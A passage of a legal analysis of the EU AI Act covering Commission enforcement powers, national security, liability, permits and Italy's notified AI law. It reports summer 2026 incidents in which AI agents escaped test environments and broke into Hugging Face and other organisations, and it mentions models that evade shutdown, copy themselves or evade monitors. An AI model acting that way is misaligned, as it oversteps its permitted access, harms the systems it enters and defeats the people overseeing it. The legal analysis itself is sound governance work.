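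A national authority can ask the Commission to use these powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Unlike a request about a system, a request about a model has no deadline for an answer. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under EU rules, national authorities can ask the panel for support, so a worried authority could at least present its evidence to experts whose warnings the Commission is likely to take seriously.

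A state that found these procedures too slow might turn to the treaty and argue that the AI Act's rules on models should have included a safeguard clause for states, since Article 114(10) calls for one "in appropriate cases". But that phrase leaves the legislators a choice, and they could say that they had provided for emergencies by giving the Commission the power to have models withdrawn. Even if a court disagreed, it would probably rule against the EU's rules, since it could hardly write the missing clause itself.

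### The incidents of summer 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

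Suppose the imagined member state had already adopted its fifth measure, the power of immediate suspension, and wanted to use it.

On 31 July, the authority learns of both disclosures and drafts an order to withdraw the models. It could argue that nobody else can act until the Commission's enforcement powers start on Sunday, 2 August, but the developers' duties have already applied for a year. In *Commission v Germany*, the Court of Justice did not accept a gap in the EU's system as a reason for a state to add its own requirements, and a gap of two days would be an even weaker reason.

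By 3 August, the Commission has its powers, and the authority can lawfully respond mainly by making requests. It can ask the Commission to examine the models, but the Commission has no deadline for replying. If the authority suspects that the developers' own chatbots or coding agents break the Act, it can also ask the AI Office to investigate them, and the AI Office has until 3 December to say whether it will.

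On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, so this was a check on the whole industry as well as a response to the incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the questions also covered copyright.

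On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers must get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

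On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The office formally requested information about security (including whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models.

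In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the new questions, which covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By late November, almost four months after the disclosures, none of the reported steps had restricted a model, and all of them fell within the first level of the Commission's powers. That pace may be reasonable for an investigation, because the companies had reported the incidents themselves and were cooperating, but it would be much too slow if a model were still attacking hospitals.

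The table sets out who could have acted under the AI Act in August 2026.

| Target | National authority | Commission, through the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| A released frontier model | Could only ask the Commission to act | Could demand information and access, and request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| The developer's own chatbot or coding agent | Could usually only ask the AI Office to act | Could investigate and order changes or withdrawal if the system broke the Act |
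| Another company's product built on the model | Could order changes or withdrawal if the product broke a prohibition or a transparency rule | Could act against the underlying model |
| A model still in testing | Had no power under the Act | Had disputed powers |

National authorities could also have used other laws, such as those on computer crime, if the agents had entered systems in their country.

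Immediate suspension would have achieved little in these cases. The agents broke out of the developers' own tests, and an order removing a chatbot from one country's market would not have changed how an American laboratory ran its experiments. Suspension would be more useful if customers were misusing a released model or a released agent were causing damage on its own. Even then, people across the border could keep using the model against targets in the suspending state, so an EU-wide withdrawal would protect that state much better.

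### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market (last row of the table), which matters for both the Commission and the member states. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's reach.

The Commission could reasonably answer that the exclusion covers only testing before release, so it would no longer apply if the developer had already released the model when the test went wrong. It could also answer that if the developer had other systemic-risk models on the EU market, Article 55 would require the developer to manage risks from their development and to secure the infrastructure they run on. Questions about how the developer contains models during tests are relevant to those duties, even if the Commission can't police each test.

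A third, weaker answer is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world. The answer is weaker because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, such as a driverless car on a public road, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that meaning well.

The lawyers' argument could backfire on developers, because if pre-release testing lies outside the Act, member states can probably regulate it, as they can training. A state could then require laboratories on its territory to isolate their tests from the internet, or give an authority the power to stop a test that had gone wrong. Such a power would suit the 2026 incidents much better than a suspension of sales. It would not reach laboratories in California, however, whereas the Commission can question those laboratories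 because they sell their models in the EU.

### One enforcer or several

The best reason for a single enforcer is that few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began, and Fortune reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Divided among 27 countries, the enlarged team would leave each with about three specialists. A small authority might be unable to tell a real emergency from an alarming headline, and a mistaken suspension would harm the hospitals and companies that increasingly depend on these models.

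A single enforcer also has more influence over developers. A developer might give up a small national market rather than change its model, but it would be much more reluctant to give up the whole EU. Since the most serious dangers cross borders, a decision that covers every member state is also far more useful than one that covers only one.

The case against is that nobody else can lawfully step in if the Commission makes a mistake. It might underestimate a danger, as certifiers did with PIP, or hesitate for reasons unrelated to safety. The Commission promotes the use of AI in Europe and conducts trade talks with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, so it has reasons to avoid a confrontation. It also relies heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers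 urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. They also wanted the Commission to be ready, if necessary, to remove models from the market. The signatories were campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their point about verification is sound, because the Commission can't withdraw a model in time if it learns of the danger only when the developer chooses to report it.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (*A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, 2024) compared three designs for enforcement at EU level: a department inside the Commission, agencies at arm's length from it, and a mixture of the two. They preferred the mixture as the most robust, meaning able to keep working under severe disruption. The EU has instead concentrated powers over models inside the Commission. Their argument supports a second, more independent EU body better than it supports 27 national ones, because a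 second EU body could keep expertise together while reducing dependence on one institution's judgement.

A compromise based on food law would keep a role for the member states. The AI Act could require a state to inform the Commission first, and let the state suspend a model if the Commission had not decided within, say, 48 hours. The suspension would lapse as soon as the Commission decided otherwise. As in *Fidenato*, a state would need evidence of a serious risk, and this requirement should deter most suspensions made for show. Only the EU's legislators could introduce this compromise, and it would be slower than the fifth measure, which lets the authority act without waiting for the Commission.

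A clause letting a member state suspend a dangerous model would protect that state only a little, because the model would remain available in neighbouring states. Its main benefit would be to press the Commission to decide within days, whereas at present a state that reports such a model cannot require a reply.

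## National powers that the AI Act does not cover

A member state that can't suspend a frontier model under the AI Act still has its ordinary powers. It runs intelligence services, prosecutes crimes, buys software for its ministries and decides where data centres can be built. It can use these powers against a developer without treating the model as a product. But most of these powers work only against companies with staff or computers in the country, and most frontier developers do their main work elsewhere.

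### National security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act likewise provides that the Act does not affect national powers over national security. Taken literally, these provisions would let a government call its release licence a national security measure and ignore the Act.

The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020) that a state can't escape EU law merely by adopting a measure to protect national security. French law obliged telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's calls and locations so that the authorities could use them against terrorism, among other things. France argued that this was a matter of national security and therefore outside EU privacy law. The Court found that the EU's privacy directive excluded the state's own security activities,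 such as having its agents intercept messages, but covered the duties that the state imposed on private companies.

The judges still gave France part of what it wanted. They accepted that EU law allows a state facing a serious threat to its national security to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, if a court or an independent body can review the order.

A government defending an AI licence could point out that Article 2(3) is broader than the exclusion in the privacy directive, since the AI Act "shall not, in any event," affect national security powers. This helps but is probably not enough, because the same paragraph exempts AI systems from the Act only if their purpose is *exclusively* military, defence or national security. That limit would be pointless if a state could remove any civilian chatbot from the Act by calling it a security problem.

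National security is therefore a good basis for what the state does itself. Its intelligence services can study frontier models and warn ministers about them. It can also set up a testing body. *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, wants to do this. But such a body would depend on developers for early access to their models, and a national law requiring them to give access before release would closely resemble compulsory outside testing, which the Act probably displaces.

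Orders to protect a particular site fall in between. If a data centre held a model that a hostile state wanted to steal, the government could plausibly order guards, staff vetting and isolation from the internet. The order would address a specific threat and leave the developer free to sell the model.

### Whether a loss of control counts

A civilian model that escapes its developer's control does not involve the spies, terrorists or hostile states that governments usually associate with national security.

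The definition of national security in *La Quadrature du Net* doesn't seem to require hostile intent. It covers preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, and the court gave terrorism only as an example. An AI agent that shut down a power grid would fit, whatever its developer had intended. The threat must be real and either present or foreseeable. A test showing that a particular model evades shutdown and can copy itself to other servers might be enough, but a general worry about future models would not.

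The developer would reply that the EU already treats loss of control as a product risk. *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) records a similar view from the Dutch government, which answered that the AI Act covers the models behind autonomous agents and that far-reaching autonomy may create a systemic risk. But one danger can fall under two bodies of law. For example, the EU has common rules on selling explosives for civilian use, and member states can still act to stop a bombing.

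A state's own laws may be a bigger obstacle to national action than EU law. On 25 September 2026 Nicolaï, a member of the Dutch Senate, asked five members of the government which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate, limit and if necessary immediately stop a dangerous autonomous system (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026). Nicolaï points to a draft law on the Dutch intelligence services that defines the security task of the civilian service, the AIVD, as investigating persons and organisations whose aims or activities suggest a danger to the state. Nicolaï asks whether the target would be the company, its developers, the system or the computers it runs on if the danger came from a model's own behaviour.

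The draft also allows the services to open an urgent investigation into an unforeseen threat. Nicolaï asks whether they could use this power if an AI system unexpectedly began attacking vital infrastructure, or whether they would still have to find a suspicious person or organisation first. The military service has a similar difficulty, because part of its task concerns activities that *aim* to harm the armed forces.

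These questions matter because a government gains little from its freedom under EU law if it has never given any authority this task. Nicolaï also quotes a December 2024 analysis by the two intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security. They did not consider AI taking control over people a threat to national security for the time being, and called the chance of it "very small". They expected most of the danger to come from people misusing AI. Nicolaï asks whether the incidents of summer 2026 have changed that assessment. If that assessment still stands, a Dutch government that invoked national security against a loss of control would have to explain in court why it disagreed with its own experts.

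Authorities can use some older national powers without finding anyone at fault. Under the Dutch Municipalities Act, a mayor who seriously fears a disaster may give any order needed to limit the danger. A mayor could arguably order a local data centre to disconnect a runaway AI system, and would probably be acting under public order law rather than regulating AI. The power was not designed for this purpose, and few mayors could tell whether such an order was necessary.

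### Criminal law and civil liability

Member states can use criminal law to punish conduct that the AI Act does not cover. A 2013 EU directive requires them to punish people who break into computer systems, but it sets only minimum rules and covers only intentional acts. The directive therefore leaves a gap when an AI agent breaks into a system during a test. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended to enter a real organisation's systems. A member state could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly run an AI agent that attacks others. It could also punish developers who test dangerous cyber abilities without adequate isolation.

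A criminal offence of this kind is fairly safe under EU law if it concerns behaviour and doesn't add conditions for selling a model. But the EU reminded states, in a recital accompanying its 2026 bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material, that they must not punish anyone twice for the same conduct. The recital doesn't mention frontier models, but the rule comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a developer that the Commission had already fined could invoke it.

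Prosecutors normally act after the harm has occurred, and they would have trouble bringing executives from California to trial. Extradition generally requires that the conduct also be a crime in the United States, and conduct covered by a new European offence of recklessness may not be.

Civil liability, the duty to compensate victims, can reach a foreign developer more easily, because courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. The EU has harmonised an important part of this field through its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI product won't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive is mostly maximum harmonisation, so a member state generally can't adopt stricter liability rules for defective models.

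The Product Liability Directive doesn't affect claims on other grounds, such as negligence, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for common rules on proving fault in AI cases. A member state could therefore make negligence easier to prove. It could also make whoever runs a very large training run liable for any accident during it, as some countries do for dangerous installations, and require them to have insurance.

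The state could also remove the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence matters a great deal for frontier models because their developers often discover new abilities only after training. Article 18 of the directive lets states abolish it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this and the measure is proportionate. The state must notify the Commission, whose opinion is not binding.

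Liability encourages care but can't guarantee it. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so a developer has little more to lose from a pandemic than from a much smaller disaster that would also bankrupt it. Victims might also be unable to show which model had helped the attacker. Compulsory insurance could help with the first problem, because the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. This would work only if insurers were willing to offer enough cover.

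### Protection for staff

Regulators often learn about dangers inside a company from its employees. Such warnings prompted the parliamentary questions that Willemijn Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary responsible for the digital economy, answered in October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer* (Aerdts, 2026). The questions cite a news report about an Anthropic researcher who resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

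The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects staff who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. Because the directive is a minimum harmonisation measure, which lets states go further, a state can also protect an employee who reports something dangerous but legal, such as an internal model that repeatedly evades its monitors. The state could also make secrecy agreements unenforceable against such reports and name an authority with enough expertise to receive them.

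A state could also use ordinary labour law to require employers to consult staff representatives before starting a hazardous test, or to let technicians refuse to take part.

These rules would be easy to defend, since they barely affect trade in models. But they mostly protect people who work in the member state; a researcher in San Francisco, for example, could not rely on Dutch labour law. They also produce information but don't stop anything, so they would be most useful alongside a power over the data centre or a well-informed AI Office.

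### Public procurement

A government can attach conditions when it buys AI for its own use. It could require that outsiders have tested the model for cyber and control risks, that the developer reports incidents to the buyer within a day, and that the buyer can switch to another model at short notice. For a sensitive ministry, security may justify excluding a supplier altogether. In July 2025, the Czech government barred public bodies from using the products of the Chinese company DeepSeek because of security concerns, but private users could still use them.

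The 2014 directive on EU procurement requires conditions to relate to the contract, so a ministry can set requirements for the model it is buying but cannot demand that bidders follow a general company policy. For example, it could ask how the developer tested that model, but it could not require the developer to stop research on superintelligence or disclose every model it uses internally.

Several large states buying together could persuade a developer to accept outside testing, and the developer might find it cheaper to test one version for all its customers. A small state acting alone might lose a supplier.

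### Permits for data centres

Training a frontier model takes a lot of land and electricity, and both usually require permission from a public authority. Questions in the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) mention an existing ban on "hyperscale" data centres at new locations and a congested electricity grid. Since 2024, the ban has applied nationally to data centres larger than 10 hectares with a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts, except in two areas in the north of the country.

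The Dutch ban shows that a state can refuse a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI. But planners look at land, noise, water and power, so the ban applies equally to a building that trains frontier models and one that stores photographs. A judge might annul a planning condition about dangerous AI if the planning law dealt only with land, noise, water and power.

The parliament would do better to pass a separate safety law, which it could model on the EU's Seveso directive on major accidents. Under the directive, companies that keep large amounts of dangerous chemicals must notify the authorities, and those with the largest amounts must also submit a safety report. The authorities must stop a plant whose precautions are seriously deficient. The directive doesn't apply to computing, but a state could adopt similar duties for large training runs. The authorities would examine security against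 theft, the isolation of tests and the company's ability to shut a system down.

A national law requiring permits for training runs would still have to pass the free-movement test, because it would restrict the freedom to set up a business in another member state. Courts also expect a permit scheme to rest on objective criteria that companies know in advance. A scheme that gave a minister unlimited discretion to refuse training runs would probably fail.

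Newer EU laws on computing narrow these powers only slightly. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires large data centres to report their energy performance but lets states decide where they can be built. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers cloud companies and data centres and generally lets states require stronger security.

The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act could matter more. In April 2025 the Commission said it aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits for efficient facilities. If the final law only sets deadlines for permit decisions, a safety authority would have to decide faster. If it limits the reasons for refusing a permit, it could displace part of a national scheme, unless legislators make an exception for safety.

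In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on rules that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in certain sensitive technologies, including AI. The final decision would remain with the state concerned, which could block a foreign takeover of an AI laboratory or attach security conditions to it.

Investment screening can't become a general safety regime, because it applies only when someone invests in a laboratory, not when the owners stay the same. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), the Court of Justice also required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Hungary had blocked a firm with owners outside the EU from buying a gravel company, and the Court did not accept the local supply of gravel as such an interest. Control over a model that could help make a pathogen would be a far stronger reason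 to block a purchase.

### Online services from another member state

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 limits a government's power to regulate chatbots through general internet law. It gives the main authority over an online service to the member state where the provider has its seat. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have Irish companies, so Ireland has more power under this directive than the Netherlands over services that these Irish companies provide.

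*Google Ireland* (C-376/22, 2023) concerned an Austrian law that required large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for handling complaints about illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok argued that Austria could not impose it on their Irish companies.

The e-Commerce Directive lets a state act against "a given information society service" from another member state to protect public health or public security, which expressly includes national security. The state must first notify the Commission and ask the provider's home state to act, though it can skip these steps in an emergency. The Court of Justice held that this exception covers measures against a particular service but not general rules for a category of services. Otherwise a provider could face 27 sets of rules, which the directive was meant to prevent.

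If a Dutch law imposed safety duties on all AI chatbots, the e-Commerce Directive would prevent the government from enforcing it against an Irish provider, even if the AI Act did not cover those duties. An exception in the Directive would allow the government to act against a specific chatbot that presented a serious risk, but it would not restore the powers that the AI Act reserves for the AI Office.

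Duties to provide information can fail for the same reason. In 2024, in a group of cases that included *Airbnb Ireland*, the Court held that Italy could not impose general duties on online platforms and search engines based in other member states to join a register, supply detailed information about their business and pay a contribution. Member states also have slightly less room to impose stricter liability, because the Court held in *eDate Advertising* (2011) that an online provider must not face stricter requirements than its home state's law imposes, and the directive's definition of such requirements includes rules on liability.

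The directive doesn't protect a company that has no EU seat and serves Dutch users directly from the United States. It also doesn't stop the Dutch government from regulating a data centre in the Netherlands, because a training run is not an online service. Google's Irish company would need a Dutch permit to train there, just as it needs one to build there.

The country where a developer has its headquarters can do far more, and no member state has as much power over an American developer as the United States does. *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026) answers questions about Anthropic switching off two of its model families worldwide in connection with an American export ban.

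### The Dutch cabinet and a ban on superintelligence

The Dutch parliament discussed new AI rules repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the Christian Democrats, supported an idea from Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt to look seriously at new rules (Nieuws.nl, *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*, 2026). On 5 October, Aerdts answered MPs' questions about models that had broken into organisations from their test environments (Aerdts, *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*, 2026).

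On 26 October, Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) reported that the cabinet saw no merit in a ban on superintelligent AI. The cabinet acknowledged the concerns and did not rule out that rapid progress could eventually create risks that disrupt society. The report gives no reason for the rejection, legal or otherwise. It appeared on the day Aerdts answered Stoffer's questions about the safety risks of advanced AI, which probably prompted it.

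In other parliamentary documents, the cabinet tends to point to EU law when members ask about limits on AI. In June a committee asked at what point the government would stop AI development or regulate it further. Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, pointed to the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models and its adjustable risk categories. In 2024, members had asked an earlier cabinet whether the Netherlands should act before the Act took full effect. In its answer to the Tweede Kamer, that cabinet also pointed to the Act, calling it the legal foundation for regulating AI as a product.

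These answers make it plausible that EU law influenced the rejection, but they don't establish it, because referring to the AI Act as the existing framework is different from arguing that it forbids a national ban. On the better reading of the Act's research exclusion, the Act forbids a national ban on release but not one on development.

The cabinet also had political reasons to refuse. In the summer, the Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) set out a plan to pursue safe AI with other countries while using AI for security and defence. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a November letter to parliament in which the cabinet said it wanted to benefit from AI and control its reliance on foreign powers. A government with those aims might reject a ban even if it were free to adopt one.

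The British government was free to ban superintelligence and also refused. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two houses of parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach. The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act can't explain its decision. Maximum harmonisation may make refusing easier for a Dutch minister, who can refer the question to Brussels, but the Netherlands might not have banned superintelligence even without it.

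### The training permit, the reporting duty and the ban

**The permit for large training runs** (measure 3) has the best chance in court if the parliament writes it as a safety rule for facilities on national territory, confines it to dangers that arise during training, and treats domestic and foreign companies alike. A court would then more likely than not uphold it, although the risk is higher for a model that the developer intends to sell in the EU. National security would strengthen the case for strict conditions at a particular site but is a poor basis for the whole scheme.

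A developer could avoid the permit by training in another country. It might also split a training run between several data centres, so the law would need to count the total computing power used to train a model across all of them.

**Reporting of internal models** (measure 4) could be a condition of the same permit, supported by whistleblower protection. A separate duty could cover companies that run a frontier model on servers in the country, for instance to write software, but do not train it there. The state would have to protect trade secrets and ask only for what it needs, such as safety test results and a description of how the company uses the model. After the Italian cases, it could not demand the same information from every Irish chatbot provider with Dutch users. The authority would therefore learn about a model running in Rotterdam but not about a more capable one running in California.

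**The ban on developing superintelligence** (measure 6) would need criminal penalties or an order to stop work. A state can probably adopt it for development on its territory, but it is harder to defend than the permit. A developer would argue that a permit is a milder way to achieve the same aim, and would invoke the freedoms of science and business in the EU's Charter. The government's best answer is that a permit offers no protection if nobody knows how to contain the system. Courts usually let the state choose its level of protection, but they would expect evidence that the danger is more than speculation.

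The definition is also a problem, because people must be able to tell in advance what a criminal law forbids. A laboratory can't know before training whether a model will far outperform the best humans at nearly every task. The parliament would have to ban something measurable instead, such as training runs above a certain size or research in which AI systems improve their successors without human approval. A size limit would resemble the training permit if every application were refused, and it might become outdated as developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power.

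The parliament could extend the ban to national companies that train abroad, since many criminal laws already apply to citizens abroad. It would then also have to justify restricting those companies' freedom to buy computing services in other member states, and check whether EU law required it to notify the Commission of the draft before adopting it. A company that objected could move its headquarters to another member state and train there.

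## How the Commission vets draft national AI laws

A member state that drafts its own AI rules often has to send them to the Commission before adopting them, even if it is sure that it needs no permission. *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* requires this for technical rules on products and online services. The Commission can't veto a draft under the directive, but if a state skips the procedure, its own courts may refuse to apply the rule. Italy notified the Commission of its draft AI law in 2024, and the changes it then made are the best available evidence of how the Commission reads the AI Act when a state tries to add to it.

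### Which drafts a state must send, and how long it must wait

The directive applies to "technical regulations". These include compulsory requirements for a product's safety, testing or labelling, and general rules aimed specifically at online services. They also include laws that ban making or selling a product, or providing an online service. A law that affects online services only incidentally doesn't count. For example, a state would have to notify a law that made chatbots check their users' ages, but not a rise in corporate tax, even though chatbot companies would pay it.

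The state must send the draft while it can still make substantial changes, and it must explain why it needs the rule. It then has to wait, a period known as the standstill:

1. The state can't adopt the draft for three months after the Commission receives it. The Commission and the other member states may send comments, which the state must take into account as far as possible.
2. If the Commission or another member state thinks the draft may obstruct free movement, it can send a "detailed opinion" within those three months. The standstill then lasts six months in total for rules on products and four for rules on online services. The state has to tell the Commission what it plans to do about the objections.
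3. If the EU is already legislating on the same matter, the Commission can extend the standstill to 12 months, and it can last 18 if the Council adopts a position in the meantime.

Afterwards the state may adopt its rule even if the Commission still objects, though the Commission can then take the state to the Court of Justice. Other governments' objections could matter too. Ireland, for instance, could send a detailed opinion against a Dutch law that affected AI companies with Irish subsidiaries.

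If the Commission does not respond to a draft notified under the 2015 directive, the member state may adopt it once the waiting period ends, but the rule may still conflict with the AI Act. In the derogation procedure, by contrast, a national rule counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline.

A state can skip the standstill if serious and unforeseeable circumstances threaten public health or safety. According to the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief*, the Commission decides whether the urgency is justified. A government could plausibly invoke this exception after a large AI-driven cyberattack. It could then adopt its law sooner, but the exception would not restore any power that the AI Act had taken away.

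### Why an unnotified rule is unenforceable

The directive doesn't specify what happens to a rule that a state failed to notify. The Court of Justice answered this in *CIA Security* (C-194/94, 1996). Two companies had asked a Belgian court to stop the sale of a competitor's burglar alarm, claiming it lacked the approval that Belgian law required. Belgium had never notified the approval rules. The Court held that national judges must not apply unnotified rules against individuals, because notification lets the EU catch trade barriers before they arise, and states would have little reason to notify if they could enforce their rules anyway.

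*Unilever Italia* (C-443/98, 2000) extended this to a state that notifies its draft but adopts it before the standstill ends. Unilever had delivered olive oil to an Italian company, which refused to pay because the labels did not comply with an Italian law on stating the oil's origin. Italy had adopted that law during the standstill. The Court held that the Italian judge should not apply it, even though the dispute was between two private companies.

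The same could happen to a national licence for frontier models. If the Netherlands adopted one without notifying the Commission, a Dutch bank that had ordered an unlicensed model could not use the law to get out of the contract. The developer would not have to show that the licence was unnecessary or disproportionate, because the failure to notify would be enough.

### Italy's notification

The Italian government approved its AI bill in April 2024, before the EU had completed its adoption of the AI Act. It notified the Commission of the bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force. The bill covered AI use in areas including health care, the professions, the courts and public administration. It did not require licences, safety tests or any other serious safeguard for frontier models.

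The Commission answered with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, dates it to 4 November 2024. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* gives 5 November, when the Commission sent it, according to the Italian Senate. The difference had no practical effect because the Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025, after even a six-month standstill would have ended.

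Another Italian file in the Commission's database, number 26368, contains a detailed opinion of 15 January 2025. The European Commission's *Request for supplementary information from the Commission* (2024) shows that this file concerns age-check rules for pornographic websites, not the AI law. In that request, the Commission asked whether the rules would apply to providers based in other member states and, if so, how Italy would comply with *Google Ireland*, the judgment against general national duties for online services from elsewhere in the EU. A government that notified a safety law for all chatbots should expect the same questions.

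Accounts differ on how much of the AI law the Commission's opinion covered. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, writes that it concerned only two articles, on data centres and on labelling, because only these contained technical rules. The Senate's committee on EU affairs listed Commission objections to many more articles, as reproduced in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The committee's list is probably the better guide, since it goes through the opinion point by point and Hogan Lovells describes much the same objections. Perhaps Italy had to notify the Commission of only the two articles, but the Commission chose to comment on the whole bill.

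### What the Commission wanted and what Italy adopted

The table follows the committee's list. The last column describes the law as adopted.

| Matter | Notified draft | Commission's objection or request | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the AI Act | Courts must read the law in line with EU law in general | Mention the AI Act specifically | Mentions the AI Act |
| Definitions | Italy's own definitions of AI systems and models | Refer to the Act's definitions | Refers to them |
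| Labelling | A visible or audible sign on AI-made audiovisual content | Overlaps with the Act and exceeds it | No such rule |
| Patients | A right to know about the use of AI, its benefits and its decision logic | Limit the right to the use of AI | A right to know about the use of AI |
| Professions | AI only for supporting tasks | Remove limits on systems that are not high-risk | Nearly the same limit, in softer words |
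| Courts | AI only for organising work and legal research | Align the rule with the Act's exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk | Judges keep every decision on law, facts and evidence |
| Data centres | Public buyers favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Clarify "critical" and limit it to national security | Public buyers may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
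| Supervision | Two government agencies | Ensure that the authorities are independent | The same two agencies, alongside the financial regulators |
| Unlawful uses of AI | The government may write further rules | The Act already has provisions on penalties | The government keeps this power |

Lawyers disagree about the result for patients. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) describes the adopted law as still requiring doctors to explain the benefits of AI and its decision logic. But the text that the lower house approved in June 2025, published in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), mentions only a right to be informed about the use of AI. Both houses have to pass the same text, and the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September 2025 (Liguori, *New Italian Legislation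 on Artificial Intelligence*), so Cleary Gottlieb seems to have described the earlier draft. Law 132/2025 entered into force on 10 October.

ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), written the day after the Senate's first vote, concluded that Italy had corrected only the definitions. Agrati found more changes and thought Italy had broadly accepted the objections, though she still considered an infringement case possible. The texts show more changes, as Agrati found, but ADVANT Nctm was right that the Senate had not changed the choice of supervisors.

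### Which changes the Commission caused

In November 2024 the Senate's committee on EU affairs accepted all the proposed amendments, assuming that they would respect the Commission's opinion. The Commission therefore probably influenced the amendments in general, though some of the changes also had other causes.

The labelling rule is the clearest case of Commission influence. The draft required AI-generated or AI-altered content to carry a visible "IA" mark (the Italian abbreviation for AI) or an audio announcement, at the start and end of a broadcast. The AI Act requires providers to make such content detectable as artificial and some users to disclose it, but leaves the form more open. After the Commission objected, the Senate deleted the whole article.

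Under the Court's *Variola* judgment of 1973, a state may not repeat an EU regulation in national law, because this hides the rule's European origin. Italy's labelling duty was therefore open to challenge for repeating the AI Act as well as for adding to it.

Italy probably had more than one reason to adopt the AI Act's definitions. The Commission asked it to refer to them, but on 2 July 2024, a month before Italy notified the bill, the Senate's committee on constitutional affairs had already suggested aligning the definition of AI models with the Act. The Commission's request probably made an already likely change more certain. The specific mention of the Act also matched a Commission request, though *Principi e finalità della legge italiana* traces it to an amendment that began in parliament.

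Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems or general-purpose models. Senators added this clause after the opinion, and the committee's list contains no request for it. It looks like a general assurance to the Commission, but the record doesn't establish that motive.

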